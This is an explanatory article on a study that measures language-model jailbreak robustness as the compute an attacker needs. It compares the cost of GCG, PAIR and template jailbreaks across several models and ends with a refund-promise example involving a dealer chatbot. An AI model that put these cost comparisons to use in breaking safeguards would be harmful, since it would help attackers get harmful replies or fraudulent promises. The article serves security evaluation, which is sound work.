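Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Under Pressure* that 12 recently published defences failed more than 90% of the time against attacks adapted to them, although the original tests had found almost no failures. They propose stating robustness as how much computation an attacker needs, much as cryptographers describe the work needed to break a code.

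They estimate the cost of running text through a model as

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, this gives 1.4 trillion operations. One round of GCG in their setup tests 128 changed prompts and computes a gradient, so it costs about 180 trillion. They then plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent. The table shows how many trillion operations it took to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests, using GCG, PAIR or a set of ready-made jailbreak templates.

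| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example replies | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after all training | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

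The larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as many resources to attack with GCG as the smallest one, but less than three times as many with templates, so an attacker would choose templates. Tulu 3 was easier to break at the end of its training than partway through, so later training can unintentionally weaken a safeguard.

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that extra safety training made attacks on Qwen3-4B take more resources overall. That is true for PAIR and templates, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67% with the extra training. Anyone who tested only one kind of attack could have reached the wrong conclusion about this training.

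These attacks take very little compute. The GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, about one to three minutes each. The researchers allowed only ten steps per attack, whereas Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500, so "not reached" means only that a very short search failed. Counting operations also leaves out an expert's time and the risk of losing an account.

The study measured general jailbreaks, but the same method would work for a chosen output. A tester could count an attack as successful only if the reply contained the target, then report how the success rate for each target rises with computation. These results could help a car dealer choose safeguards for its chatbot. If an attacker can spend a few dollars to make the chatbot promise a refund, and the promise is worth $20,000, training that raises the cost to $200 won't deter anyone, but requiring an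 employee to approve refunds probably will.
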